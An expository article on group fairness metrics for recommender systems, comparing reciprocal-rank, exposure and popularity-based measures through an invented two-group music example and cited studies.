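# Multi-attribute group fairness metrics for recommendation: reciprocal rank, exposure and popularity alignment

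## How recommendation lists are scored for groups of users

A recommender system picks a few items, such as songs, films, products or job openings, from a large catalogue for each user. Most recommenders learn from a log of past activity, such as plays, purchases, clicks and ratings. They use the log to estimate how well each item would suit a given user, sort the catalogue by that estimate and show the user only the first k items in order, called a top-k list. Interfaces have little room, so k is typically small, between 1 and 20 according to Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*.

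A recommender system can serve some users well and others badly. When the badly served users share a gender, age or nationality, the difference becomes a matter of group fairness, and researchers have proposed many metrics for it. Some compare how high in the list each group finds the items it wants. Others compare which items each group is shown, or how well the popularity of the recommended items fits each group's taste. Two of these metrics can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

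### Testing a list against the past

Scoring a list requires some knowledge of what the user wanted. A company can get it by testing the system on live users, but that costs time and money, so most academic work uses offline evaluation, which tests the system on interactions that already happened. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which more than 70% of published studies relied on this method. The researcher splits the log of interactions in two. The recommender learns from the larger part, the training history, and the researcher holds back the rest. In the simplest version, the researcher holds back one interaction per user, and the item in it is that user's target item. The user chose this item, but the recommender has no record of the choice. A good list contains the target item, preferably near the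 top.

*Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 75 recent papers on sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. In 77.3% of the papers, the test hid each user's last interaction.

The method has known weaknesses. It tests each user on a single hidden item, so a list of good suggestions scores zero if that item is missing. Accuracy scores therefore come out too low, possibly by different amounts for different groups. Hiding each user's last interaction also lets a recommender learn from events that happened after some of the hidden items, and Gusak and colleagues found that the choice of split can change which model scores best. Fairness comparisons have the same problems because they use the same scores.

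### Fairness to users and fairness to items

Robin Burke's *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017) distinguishes unfairness to consumers, who receive a recommender's lists, from unfairness to providers, whose goods appear in them.

User-side fairness is fairness towards the people who receive recommendations. In response to one complaint about this kind of fairness, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided on 18 February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025) reported that the algorithm showed adverts for "typically female professions" mainly to women. The case concerned adverts, but a list of recommended jobs could do the same harm.

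Item-side fairness is fairness towards the items, and so towards the sellers or artists behind them. Rampisela points out that a recommended song on a streaming service may earn its artist a royalty. If the service recommends the same few songs to everybody, the other artists lose that chance.

User fairness and item fairness are also usually measured differently. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, describe user fairness in terms of effectiveness, with equally good lists for every group, and item fairness in terms of exposure, the attention an item can expect from how often and how high up it appears. Exposure is scarce because a slot that goes to one artist cannot go to another. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, point out that recommendation quality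 is not scarce in this way, because improving one user's list takes nothing away from anyone else's. A gap in quality between two groups of users is therefore a reason to improve the worse lists and seldom a reason to worsen the better ones. Exposure also matters for user fairness, though, when the concern is that two groups of users see different items.

Which groups to compare is partly a legal matter. Groups are defined by a sensitive attribute, a characteristic of users across which unequal treatment is a concern. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2022) studied gender and age, and pointed to anti-discrimination law such as Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also lists nationality, religion, occupation and race. In practice, researchers use the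 attributes that public datasets record. The survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) counts 27 uses of MovieLens, a collection of film ratings that includes users' gender, age and occupation, and three of FourSquare, a dataset of locations that includes only gender.

Researchers then choose how to sort the recorded values into groups. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) divides the MovieLens ages into 18–24, 25–49 and 50 or over, and reduces occupation to working or not working. Together with gender, these make 12 intersectional groups, such as working women aged 25 to 49. Boratto and colleagues split the ages in the same dataset into only two groups.

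### From many lists to one number

A fairness score comes out of the lists in three steps: score each user's list, average the scores within each group, and turn the group averages into one number for the disparity. Write $L_u$ for the list that user $u$ receives, $s(L_u)$ for its score and $n_g$ for the number of users in group $g$. Then

$$\bar{s}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{u \in g} s(L_u), \qquad D = F(\bar{s}_1, \ldots, \bar{s}_m)$$

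where $F$ is some way of comparing the $m$ group averages. The plainest choice of $F$ is the largest group gap (UF for short), the average of the best-served group minus the average of the worst-served one. If $s$ measures exposure, it yields a whole row of numbers, one per item, and the group average is a profile of what the group sees. The steps stay the same. As Ekstrand and colleagues remark, the averaging step brings in nothing new: it is the ordinary evaluation of a recommender, broken down by group.

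Every step involves a choice, however, and each choice can reverse the verdict.

Boratto and colleagues ran ten recommenders on MovieLens, including one that simply suggests the most popular films. They compared the accuracy that two age groups received, using NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain, which gives a list more credit for relevant items near the top). The most-popular recommender had the widest gap, 0.038. Yet it tied for the smallest difference, 0.006, in the relevance scores predicted for the two groups. The second comparison uses whole distributions instead of averages, but the reversal probably has more to do with what each comparison measures. A system that rates films by overall popularity hardly distinguishes between age groups, but popularity predicts one group's choices better than the other's.

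Groups can have similar average scores even when scores vary widely within each group. In experiments by Rampisela and colleagues, the most accurate film recommender had a Gini index of 0.130 across the 12 groups and 0.705 across individual users (the index is 0 when everyone scores the same and approaches 1 as one person gets all the benefit). Part of this difference arises because the test is coarse, and about 62% of users scored zero because they had no relevant film among their ten recommendations.

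When a test has several targets per user, Gusak and colleagues prefer to average within each user before averaging across users, because otherwise the most active users dominate the result.

A gap between two averages is not enough to identify its cause. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a study of a search engine, by Mehrotra and others, in which older users were more satisfied than younger ones. The gap nearly disappeared once the researchers matched queries by type and difficulty, because younger users were issuing queries that were harder for the engine to satisfy. Ekstrand and colleagues take the finding as a guide to where engineers should put their effort, not as evidence that the gap was harmless.

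Different ways of comparing the same group averages can make different models look fairer. Rampisela and colleagues prompted several language models to recommend films based on each user's history. The gap between the best-served and worst-served of the 12 groups was smaller for Ministral-8B (0.290) than for Llama-3.1-8B (0.356), so Ministral looks fairer by that measure. But the worst-off quarter of the groups averaged 0.086 with Llama and 0.059 with Ministral, so somebody who cares most about those groups would pick Llama.

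Dividing the standard deviation of the group averages by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation, can also change the result. On a music dataset, adding each user's gender, age and country to Ministral's prompt lowered its overall accuracy from 0.310 to 0.208 and barely changed the standard deviation (0.178 against 0.179), but the coefficient of variation rose from 0.625 to 0.841. Whether fairness got worse depends on whether a gap of a given size matters more when everyone's recommendations are poor.

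### Two groups, two systems

An item's popularity is its share of all interactions in the training data. In an invented example, a music service has 104 songs, of which four are hits and 100 are niche songs. Each hit has 12.5% of all plays and each niche song has 0.5%, so the four hits together account for half of the plays.

Listeners replay songs, so a song from someone's history may turn up in that person's list and may also be the target item. (Tests on films or products usually drop items the user has already seen. Gusak and colleagues skipped that filter for datasets in which people naturally return to the same items.)

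The listeners fall into two equally large groups, A and B, which differ in one sensitive attribute, such as age. All listeners have equally long histories. Hits make up 80% of plays for every listener in group A and 20% for every listener in group B, which averages to the 50% share that hits have overall. Target items follow the same mix, and within each class every song is equally likely to be the target. For a listener in group A, the target is therefore a hit 80% of the time, and each hit has a 20% chance of being the target.

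Real datasets contain users with both kinds of taste. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) labels users as popularity-biased if at least half of what they consumed comes from the most popular fifth of the items, and otherwise as niche-biased. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) defines niche users as those whose histories have a lower average popularity than the median user's. Either rule would put group A on the popular side and group B on the niche side. But both rules group people by taste, whereas A and B are age groups whose tastes happen to differ. This complicates fairness, because a system that caters to taste will treat users unequally by age, a sensitive attribute.

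Two systems each recommend five songs to every listener:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits in the history | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that a given hit is the target | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that a given niche song is the target | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| List from System 1 | the four hits in random order, then one random niche song | the four hits in random order, then one random niche song |
| List from System 2 | the same as from System 1 | one random hit, then four random niche songs |

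Both systems pick niche songs without considering the listener's favourites. A real recommender would do better, but this simplification keeps the arithmetic short and leaves popularity as the only thing that varies.

System 1 exaggerates a pattern found in real recommenders. In the experiments in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025), niche users consistently had the highest popularity lift, a sign that their recommendations leaned disproportionately towards popular items. System 2 corrects for this by making one song in five on group B's lists a hit, the same share as in group B's histories, while group A sees no change.

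Whether System 1 or System 2 is fairer to group B depends on how fairness is measured. System 1 gives everyone the same kind of list, which largely fits a definition of fairness as equal treatment. System 2 deliberately treats the age groups differently. Ma and colleagues caution that a difference between lists need not be unfair, since it may reflect a real difference in preference, and in this example the preferences differ by construction. But System 2 shows group B only one of the four hits that System 1 shows, so a listener in that group looking for a particular hit may not find it.

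Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reviewed more than 160 publications and found that most did not make clear what normative claim lay behind their work. Without such a claim, it is hard to decide what to measure for groups A and B. Someone who wants both groups to find their songs equally easily needs to know how high the target items rank in each group's lists, and whether System 2 raises them for group B. Someone who worries that the two groups are being shown different music needs to know how far their recommendations differ. If the complaint is that group B keeps getting hits it does not much care for, the relevant comparison is between the popularity of its recommendations and that of the songs it already plays. System 2 may do better than System 1 on one of these measures and worse on another, and the operator of the service then still has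 to choose between the systems.

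## Reciprocal-rank disparity

Groups A and B find their songs equally easily if their target items sit equally high in their lists. The reciprocal rank turns that position into a score. A target in first place earns 1, in second place 1/2 and in fifth place 1/5, and a target missing from the list earns 0. The average over a group's members is the group's mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

$$\mathrm{MRR}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{u \in g} \mathrm{RR}_u, \qquad \mathrm{RR}_u = \begin{cases} 1/r_u & \text{if } r_u \le k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

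where $r_u$ is the position of user $u$'s target and $k$ is the length of the list. The disparity between two groups is the difference between their MRRs. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FAIRREC*, use it in a tool that searches a recommender's users for badly served groups, and with more than two groups they take the largest gap. When a test hides several items per user, the usual convention is to count only the one that ranks highest.

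System 1 puts the four hits first in random order, so a target that is a hit earns on average

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 0.521.$$

A niche target has a 1% chance of being the song in fifth place, so it earns $0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.002$. Weighting these by how often each group wants a hit gives

$$\mathrm{MRR}_A = 0.8 \times 0.521 + 0.2 \times 0.002 = 0.417, \qquad \mathrm{MRR}_B = 0.2 \times 0.521 + 0.8 \times 0.002 = 0.106.$$

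The gap in reciprocal rank is 0.311, and group A's score is about four times group B's. Both groups get the same kind of list, so the whole gap comes from differences in what the groups are looking for.

A gap of 0.311 is hard to translate into positions because the scale is uneven. Moving a target from first place to second lowers its reciprocal rank by 0.5, while moving it from fifth to sixth lowers it by about 0.03. On a five-song list, a target that falls from fifth place drops out and loses the full 0.2. Most of group B's targets are missing from the list, so its score of 0.106 does not mean that they typically sit in ninth or tenth place.

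Two groups can have the same MRR but very different chances of seeing their targets. Suppose the target is ranked first for a fifth of the users in one group and missing for the rest, while in another group it is ranked fifth for every user. Both groups have an MRR of 0.2, so the gap is zero, but the target appears in the list for 20% of the first group and 100% of the second. Whether the two groups are served equally well depends on how far down the list people read.

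### Other scores for the same lists

Several other scores also use the target's position. The table applies them to System 1, where $r$ is the position and $n$ is the number of items ranked. AUC needs a ranking of the whole catalogue, so we assume that System 1 continues its list with the other 99 niche songs in random order. We round gaps after subtraction.

| Score for one target | Group A | Group B | Gap |
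|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank: $1/r$ in the top five, else 0 | 0.417 | 0.106 | 0.311 |
| NDCG: $1/\log_2(r+1)$ in the top five, else 0 | 0.513 | 0.131 | 0.382 |
| AUC: $(n-r)/(n-1)$ | 0.884 | 0.582 | 0.303 |
| Miss rate: 0 in the top five, else 1 (lower is better) | 0.198 | 0.792 | 0.594 |

NDCG discounts lower positions more gently than reciprocal rank does. A target in second place scores 0.63 instead of 0.5, and one in fifth place scores 0.39 instead of 0.2. In the example of two groups with equal MRR, the group with targets in fifth place would have a much higher NDCG, 0.39 compared with 0.2.

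For a single target, AUC (area under the curve) is the share of the other items that rank below the target. Each step down the ranking lowers AUC by the same amount, 1/103 here, whether from first place to second or from 100th to 101st. A random ordering scores about 0.5, so group B's 0.582 is only slightly better than random.

These differences can reverse a comparison between models. Guo and colleagues tested four recommenders on MovieLens, dividing the users into up to 294 groups by gender, age and occupation. DeepFM had the smallest AUC gap of the four (0.234) and the largest MRR gap (0.623). (Their NDCG formula uses the model's own predicted chance of a click where the standard one uses the user's actual choice, so their NDCG gaps do not correspond to the row above.)

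The miss rate ignores order within the list. Tagliabue, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *EvalRS*, made it the basis of the fairness tests in a music recommendation contest, with lists of 100 songs. Their score, which later acquired the name MRED (miss-rate equality difference), averages each group's distance from the overall miss rate and puts a minus sign in front, so that higher is better:

$$\mathrm{MRED} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m} \left|\mathrm{MR}_g - \mathrm{MR}_{\text{all}}\right|$$

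System 1 has an overall miss rate of 0.495, and each group's miss rate differs from it by 0.297, so MRED is −0.297. In *E Pluribus Unum*, Chia, Attanasio and colleagues (2023) write the formula with a sum instead of an average, which would give −0.594 for the same lists.

The contest's gender test was narrower, comparing only the women's miss rate with that of the whole test set, which includes the women. If women are a share $p$ of the users and everyone else is a man, the difference is $(1-p)$ times the gap between women and men. This is half the gap when there are equal numbers of women and men, and a tenth of it when nine users in ten are women.

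Chia and colleagues also warn against adding such scores together. They estimate that hit rates might range from about 0.01 to 0.1 and MRED from 0.001 to 0.01, so a plain sum mostly reflects the hit rate.

All of these scores depend only on the target's position in the list. Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2025), in *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness*, compared four film recommenders and found similar precision for men and women, although the recommenders suggested more romance films to women and more action films to men.

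### Fifty candidates or the whole catalogue

Ranking every item for every user takes a lot of computing. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a shopping dataset on which one test requires ranking 172,756 items for each of 887,369 lists, or about 153 billion scores. Many researchers therefore rank the target item against a small random sample of other items. Guo and colleagues ranked it among 49 random items that the user had not interacted with, and took the top five of the 50.

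Ranking the target against 49 randomly drawn films instead of the full catalogue makes the test far easier. Suppose a model ranks a user's target 80th among the 3,883 films in MovieLens. The target misses the top five, so its reciprocal rank in a top-five list is 0. But only 79 films rank above it, and a random draw of 49 contains about one of those on average. The target will probably come first, second or third among the 50 candidates, and its expected reciprocal rank is about 0.63.

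More generally, a target in place $R$ of $N$ reaches the top $C$ against $S$ sampled items with probability

$$\sum_{i=0}^{C-1} \binom{R-1}{i}\binom{N-R}{S-i} \Big/ \binom{N-1}{S},$$

which is the chance that fewer than $C$ of the sampled items come from the $R-1$ that rank above it. For the film in 80th place this is over 99%.

Sampling can also change which group looks worse off. For example, a model might rank the target 80th for every user in one group, while in another group it ranks the target first for half the users and 2,000th for the rest. With five-film lists from the whole catalogue, the groups' MRRs are 0 and 0.5. With 50 sampled candidates, they become about 0.63 and 0.5, so the group that never sees its target in the full-catalogue lists appears better served.

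No such reversal happens with System 1, but the gap still depends on how many songs each target is tested against. Using 49 other songs instead of all 103 raises group A's MRR from 0.417 to 0.573 and group B's from 0.106 to 0.157, so the gap grows from 0.31 to about 0.42 without any change to the system.

Krichene and Rendle (2020), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, showed that scores computed on a sample of items can rank two recommenders in the wrong order, even when averaged over many samples. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (2021) found the same problem in newer models that predict a user's next choice, regardless of the dataset, the type of sampling or the number of sampled items. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) partly defends sampling because real catalogues can hold tens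 of millions of items. It describes ways to estimate the full-catalogue score from a sample, but notes that even the best estimator may be inaccurate for short lists.

The MRR gaps of 0.48 to 0.62 that Guo and colleagues report for MovieLens come from sampled candidates, so they are not comparable with results from ranking the whole catalogue. Rampisela and colleagues avoided sampled candidates because sampling inflates performance, and the highest overall MRR in their MovieLens experiments was 0.189. The models and groups also differ, so sampling is not the only reason the figures are so far apart.

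### What studies of user groups have found

Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, tested whether recommenders serve demographic groups equally well. They found differences on both datasets they used, including between men and women on MovieLens (films) and between age groups on Last.fm (music). Only some of the differences followed group size, so being a minority among the users does not fully explain poor service.

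Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2022) repeated the analysis with a different model in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*. They used 6,040 MovieLens users and about 359,000 Last.fm listeners, hid a fifth of each test user's items and generated 1,000 recommendations per person. NDCG was higher for men than for women on both datasets. On Last.fm, it fell steadily with age once the researchers made the age groups roughly equal in size. It was also higher for Last.fm listeners from countries with many users in the data, but showed no such trend when countries were ordered by GDP per head.

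The gender gap was statistically significant in NDCG on both datasets but in MRR on neither, so the study is not good evidence of an MRR gap between men and women. The age gap in MRR was significant only on Last.fm. The MRR results were probably weaker in part because MRR is a noisier score for this kind of test. Each user had several hidden items, but MRR uses only the first one that appears in the list, and a user's score drops from 1 to 0.5 when that item moves from first place to second.

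Recent work on language models has found small gaps between broad groups. In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to recommend films from the whole MovieLens catalogue and hid one film for each of 4,995 users. The hidden film appeared among the ten recommendations for 12.47% of users. This hit rate differed by 0.45 percentage points between men and women, and by 0.69 points between users under 35 and older ones. With 1,375 women in the test, 0.45 points amounts to about six women finding their film, a difference chance could easily produce.

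### Where a gap comes from

A group can score badly because the recommender has little data about its members. In the study by Neophytou and colleagues, how much a person had used the service was the strongest predictor of recommendation quality, ahead of the popularity of the person's tastes and any demographic attribute. Usage also differs between groups. According to the 2021 preprint of the study, 24% of Last.fm listeners aged 34 or over were in the lowest of seven usage bands, compared with 11% of those aged 18 or under. Poor recommendations may also lead people to use the service less, which leaves the recommender with even less data about them.

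Goksu and colleagues tried to remedy the shortage of data about women by drawing half of the training examples from women while keeping the total number the same. This meant about 36 examples per woman and 14 per man, instead of 20 each. The gender gap grew from 0.45 to 1.21 points, and the overall hit rate fell to 11.32%. This is weak evidence against the shortage as the cause of the gap, because it comes from a single training run and the extra examples came from the same women's histories rather than from new women.

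Some tastes are also harder to predict. On MovieLens, Neophytou and colleagues found that users who liked popular films got better recommendations. On Last.fm, listeners with the most mainstream and the most unusual tastes both got good recommendations, perhaps because people replay music and the recommender can suggest artists they already know. Children's tastes may also be harder to predict. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (2025) describes earlier work in which children preferred different genres from mainstream users.

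Groups A and B are the same size and have equally long histories, so the disparity between them comes entirely from how hard their targets are to predict. Even in group B, each hit is more likely to be the target than any single niche song. Unless a system can work out which niche songs a particular listener likes, it therefore maximizes group B's MRR by ranking the four hits first.

The size of the MRR gap also depends on the model. The four recommenders that Guo and colleagues tested had nearly identical overall AUCs on MovieLens, from 0.914 to 0.921, but their largest MRR gaps on the same users and data ranged from 0.482 for Wide&Deep to 0.623 for DeepFM.

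As with the search engine in the Mehrotra study, an engineer cannot identify the cause from the gap alone. A gap of 0.311 could come from sparse data on group B, from tastes spread over 100 songs, or from a model that ignores listening histories, and each calls for a different response. To find the cause, the engineer has to change one thing at a time, for instance by comparing users with equally long histories or training a second model on the same log.

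### Closing a gap by making lists worse

Suppose the music service tries to remove the 0.311 gap by changing only group A's list. Each listener in group A now gets a random niche song, then a random hit, then three more random niche songs. Group A's MRR falls to 0.104 while group B's stays at 0.106, so the gap shrinks to 0.002.

This greatly reduces the gap, but it makes half of the listeners worse off and none better off. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other is called levelling down. It is a strong objection to judging recommendation quality by the gap alone, because quality is not scarce in the way exposure is. The objection is weaker when users compete for what the system recommends. If two groups apply for the same job openings, worse lists for one group may improve the other's prospects.

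The usual reply is to report the worst-served group's score alongside the gap. In the example, that score falls from 0.106 to 0.104, which shows that the change helped nobody.

The same check is useful on published results. Goksu and colleagues also added facts about films to their training data, and the gender gap fell from 0.45 to 0.10 points while the overall hit rate slipped from 12.47% to 12.24%. They describe this as reducing the gap while largely preserving quality. But the test had 3,620 men and 1,375 women, so it is possible to work back to the groups' own scores. Whichever gender was ahead, the lower of the two hit rates rose by at most 0.07 points and the higher one fell by at least 0.28. Nearly all of the narrowing came from the better-served group doing worse. (These differences are small enough to be chance, but so is the apparent gain in fairness.)

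The worst group's score can also be uninformative. Rampisela and colleagues used language models to recommend job titles to users in 36 groups, defined by degree, field of study and years of experience. Giving one model, GLM-4-9B, these attributes shrank the largest gap in NDCG from 0.500 to 0.083, while overall NDCG fell from 0.041 to 0.025. The worst quarter of the groups averaged zero both with and without the attributes, so the gap equalled the best group's score and shrank because that score fell. With a median of seven users per group, the best group may have been only one or two people. The worst-group score was zero in all eight job runs, so it could not distinguish the models. Every group's average and size would be needed to see which groups gained or lost.

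## Exposure disparity between user groups

Two groups can get equally accurate lists that contain very different items, as men and women did in the film study by Kheya and colleagues. Exposure can capture this difference because it covers every item on the list. Calculating it requires a position discount, a rule for how quickly attention falls down the list.

### How quickly attention falls

Three discounts are common. The reciprocal discount is the $1/r$ of MRR, and the logarithmic discount is the $1/\log_2(r+1)$ of NDCG. The geometric discount gives the item at position $r$ a weight of $\gamma^{\,r-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the chance that a reader goes on from one item to the next. This is how each divides the attention on a five-item list:

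| Position | Reciprocal | Logarithmic | Geometric, $\gamma=0.8$ | Geometric, $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | 33.9% | 29.7% | 51.6% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 21.4% | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 17.0% | 19.0% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 14.6% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 13.1% | 12.2% | 3.2% |

The geometric discount is a simple model of reading in which, with $\gamma=0.8$, one reader in five stops after each item. The logarithmic discount is more of a convention. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) adopts it because it declines smoothly and has convenient theoretical properties. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) also uses a model in which readers tend to stop once they find something relevant, so an item's exposure depends on both its position and the items above it.

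All of these discounts assume that the groups read lists the same way. If older listeners scroll further than younger ones, the fifth song in the same list gets more exposure among older listeners.

### Attention to the items a group wants

Researchers use "exposure" for two quantities on the user side. One is the attention a user's relevant items receive. In *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) sum the exposure of these items and divide by the highest sum any ranking could reach. With the logarithmic discount this is NDCG, and with the reciprocal discount and a single relevant item it is the reciprocal rank. A gap in this kind of exposure is therefore a gap in quality. For System 1 it equals the NDCG gap of 0.382.

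One advantage of writing quality as a sum over items is that the sum can be split by category. Taturyan and colleagues simulated a job platform with 8,000 users and 300 offers, some managerial, some administrative and some neither. Men and women had the same true interests, but the log sometimes failed to record a woman's interest in a managerial job or a man's in an administrative one. Rankers trained on this log served men and women equally well overall, however many records were missing. But as more records went missing, women got worse service on managerial jobs and men got worse service on administrative ones, and these two gaps cancelled out in the total.

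Taturyan and colleagues therefore require equal quality within each category. Their main version averages over all users, so part of a category gap may reflect how often each group wants that category. They also describe a variant that counts only users interested in the category. The variant gives no gap for System 1, since listeners who want a hit score 0.640 in both groups and listeners who want a niche song score 0.004 in both. System 1's overall gap comes entirely from group B wanting niche songs more often. Under System 2, group B's score on hits drops to 0.25 and its score on niche songs rises to 0.019.

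Another option is to multiply the groups' scores instead of subtracting them. *Towards Group-aware Search Success* (Wu, Mitra and Craswell, 2024) considers a search query with two meanings, each of interest to only one of two equally large groups. If a system returns results for just one meaning, the other group has no chance of success, so the product of the groups' chances is zero, although the average can still be fairly high. Lowering one group's score also never raises the product, so it doesn't reward levelling down.

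### Which items each group sees

The other quantity ignores what users want and compares what they see. Exposure Total Variation, from a Python library of fairness metrics, is a direct way to do this. Let $P_A(d)$ be the share of all the recommendations to group A that go to item $d$, and $P_B(d)$ the same for group B. Then

$$\mathrm{ETV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{d} \left|P_A(d) - P_B(d)\right|.$$

The result is 0 when both groups see the same mix of items and 1 when they have no item in common. The formula in Holistic AI's documentation, *Recommender Systems*, has an extra factor for the number of items, which would push the result far above 1, but the code, in Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.bias.metrics._recommender*, computes the version given here. The library also offers a comparison based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if group A sees any item that group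 B never sees.

The library counts an item once wherever it appears on the list, but the counts can easily be weighted by a position discount. In System 1, hits fill the first four places for every user, so they receive 87% of the log-discounted exposure in both groups. In System 2, hits still receive 87% for group A but only 34% for group B, whose users each get a single hit, in first place.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
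|---|---|---|
| Hits' share of exposure, group A | 87% | 87% |
| Hits' share of exposure, group B | 87% | 34% |
| ETV, counting songs | 0 | 0.60 |
| ETV, logarithmic discount | 0 | 0.53 |

The choice of discount moderately affects the gap in the hits' share. The gap is 53 percentage points with the logarithmic discount, 47 with the reciprocal discount, and 58 with the geometric discount at $\gamma = 0.8$ or 45 at $\gamma = 0.5$.

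Under ETV, System 1 is perfectly fair and System 2 is far from it. But ETV doesn't account for what the groups like, so it can't distinguish a service that adapts to group B's taste from one that withholds hits from group B against its wishes.

### Measuring against a target

The alternative is to decide first how much exposure each item ought to get, and then to measure how far the system departs from that. Diaz and colleagues start from the principle that items equally relevant to a person should receive equal exposure. No fixed list can satisfy it. If two songs are equally relevant and $\gamma=0.8$, the one in first place gets an exposure of 1 and the other gets 0.8. A system that shuffles the two at random gives each 0.9 on average. In general, with $h$ equally relevant items, the target for each is

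$$\frac{1}{h}\left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{h-1}\right) = \frac{1-\gamma^{h}}{h(1-\gamma)}.$$

*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to groups of users, using three kinds of exposure. System exposure $E_{ud}$ is the attention that item $d$ can expect from user $u$, averaged over any randomness in the lists. Target exposure $E^*_{ud}$ is the same quantity under an ideal system. Random exposure, the baseline, is what the item would get if the whole catalogue were shuffled at random.

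Write $\Delta_{gd}$ for system exposure minus target exposure of item $d$, averaged over the users in group $g$. With $m$ user groups, $n$ items and $q$ categories of item, two of the framework's six measures are

$$\text{GI-F} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{g}\sum_{d}\Delta_{gd}^{2}, \qquad \text{GG-F} = \frac{1}{mq}\sum_{g}\sum_{c}\Big(\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{d \in c}\Delta_{gd}\Big)^{2}.$$

GI-F (user groups to individual items) detects any single item that a group sees too much or too little. GG-F (user groups to item groups) averages over each category first, so showing a group one romance film too often can offset showing it another too rarely. Lower values are better for both.

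Wu and colleagues imagine a job portal with four candidates, two men and two women, and four jobs, two of which pay well. Every job suits every candidate, and the portal shows one job at a time, so ideally each candidate sees each job a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that each candidate sees only two of the jobs, each half the time. Every exposure is then 0.25 away from its target, so the average squared error for individuals (II-F) is 0.0625 whichever two jobs each candidate sees. GG-F does depend on which jobs they see. It is zero if each candidate sees one well-paid job and one badly paid one, but 0.0625 if the men see the well-paid jobs and the women see the others.

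In the music example, we can set each group's target to match its history, with 80% of exposure on hits for group A and 20% for group B, spread evenly over the songs in each class. With the logarithmic discount, and each list counted as one unit of exposure, GG-F is 0.0071 for System 1 and 0.0004 for System 2, so System 2 does better, the reverse of the ETV result. System 2 also does better on GI-F, by the same factor of about 19. If System 2 always gave group B the same hit instead of a random one, GG-F would not change, but GI-F would be about fifteen times as high.

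GG-F is easy to misread as a measure of how differently a system treats two groups. It measures how far each group is from its target, and a system can miss the target in the same direction for everybody. With two equally weighted groups the two effects separate exactly:

$$\text{GG-F} = \text{AG-F} + \frac{1}{q}\sum_{c}\Big(\frac{\Delta_{Ac}-\Delta_{Bc}}{2}\Big)^{2},$$

where $\Delta_{gc}$ is the average of $\Delta_{gd}$ over category $c$ and AG-F is the error that remains when all users form a single group. For System 1, about 60% of GG-F is AG-F, since both groups hear more hits than their histories call for. Only the remaining 40% comes from group B being further from its target than group A.

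### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested their measures on MovieLens, with films grouped by genre and users by gender or age. They scored 15 recommenders, each with seven levels of randomness added, and compared how the measures ranked the resulting systems. II-F mostly agreed poorly with the other five measures. GG-F agreed closely with AG-F, and more closely for gender than for age, which has more groups. The identity above gives a likely reason. When user groups are few and large, GG-F probably reflects mostly the genres that everybody sees too often or too rarely, so GG-F scores for men and women should be reported with AG-F.

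Adding randomness lowered disparity (the departure from random exposure) but also moved exposure away from relevant films. The WRMF model gave the best compromise on GI-F and GG-F, but SLIM and BPRMF beat it on II-F.

They also trained a model to reduce II-F and GG-F together. Giving GG-F some weight reduced it sharply on two MovieLens datasets, while II-F and NDCG worsened only slightly, and those losses were not statistically significant. This is encouraging, but the losses could still be real, and part of the GG-F improvement may come from a better mix of genres for everyone.

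Rampisela is more sceptical about measures that combine exposure with relevance. In her tests, II-F strongly disagreed with fairness measures based only on exposure, while AI-F, the version for all users and individual items, strongly disagreed with effectiveness measures. She concludes that no measure of this type reliably accounts for both fairness and effectiveness.

### When the average reverses

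Averaging exposure over users can also mislead. *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (Prost, Packer and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an example that compares groups of items rather than users. Relevant blue items rank above relevant orange items for each user, yet the orange items have a better average position (4.3) than the blue items (4.7).

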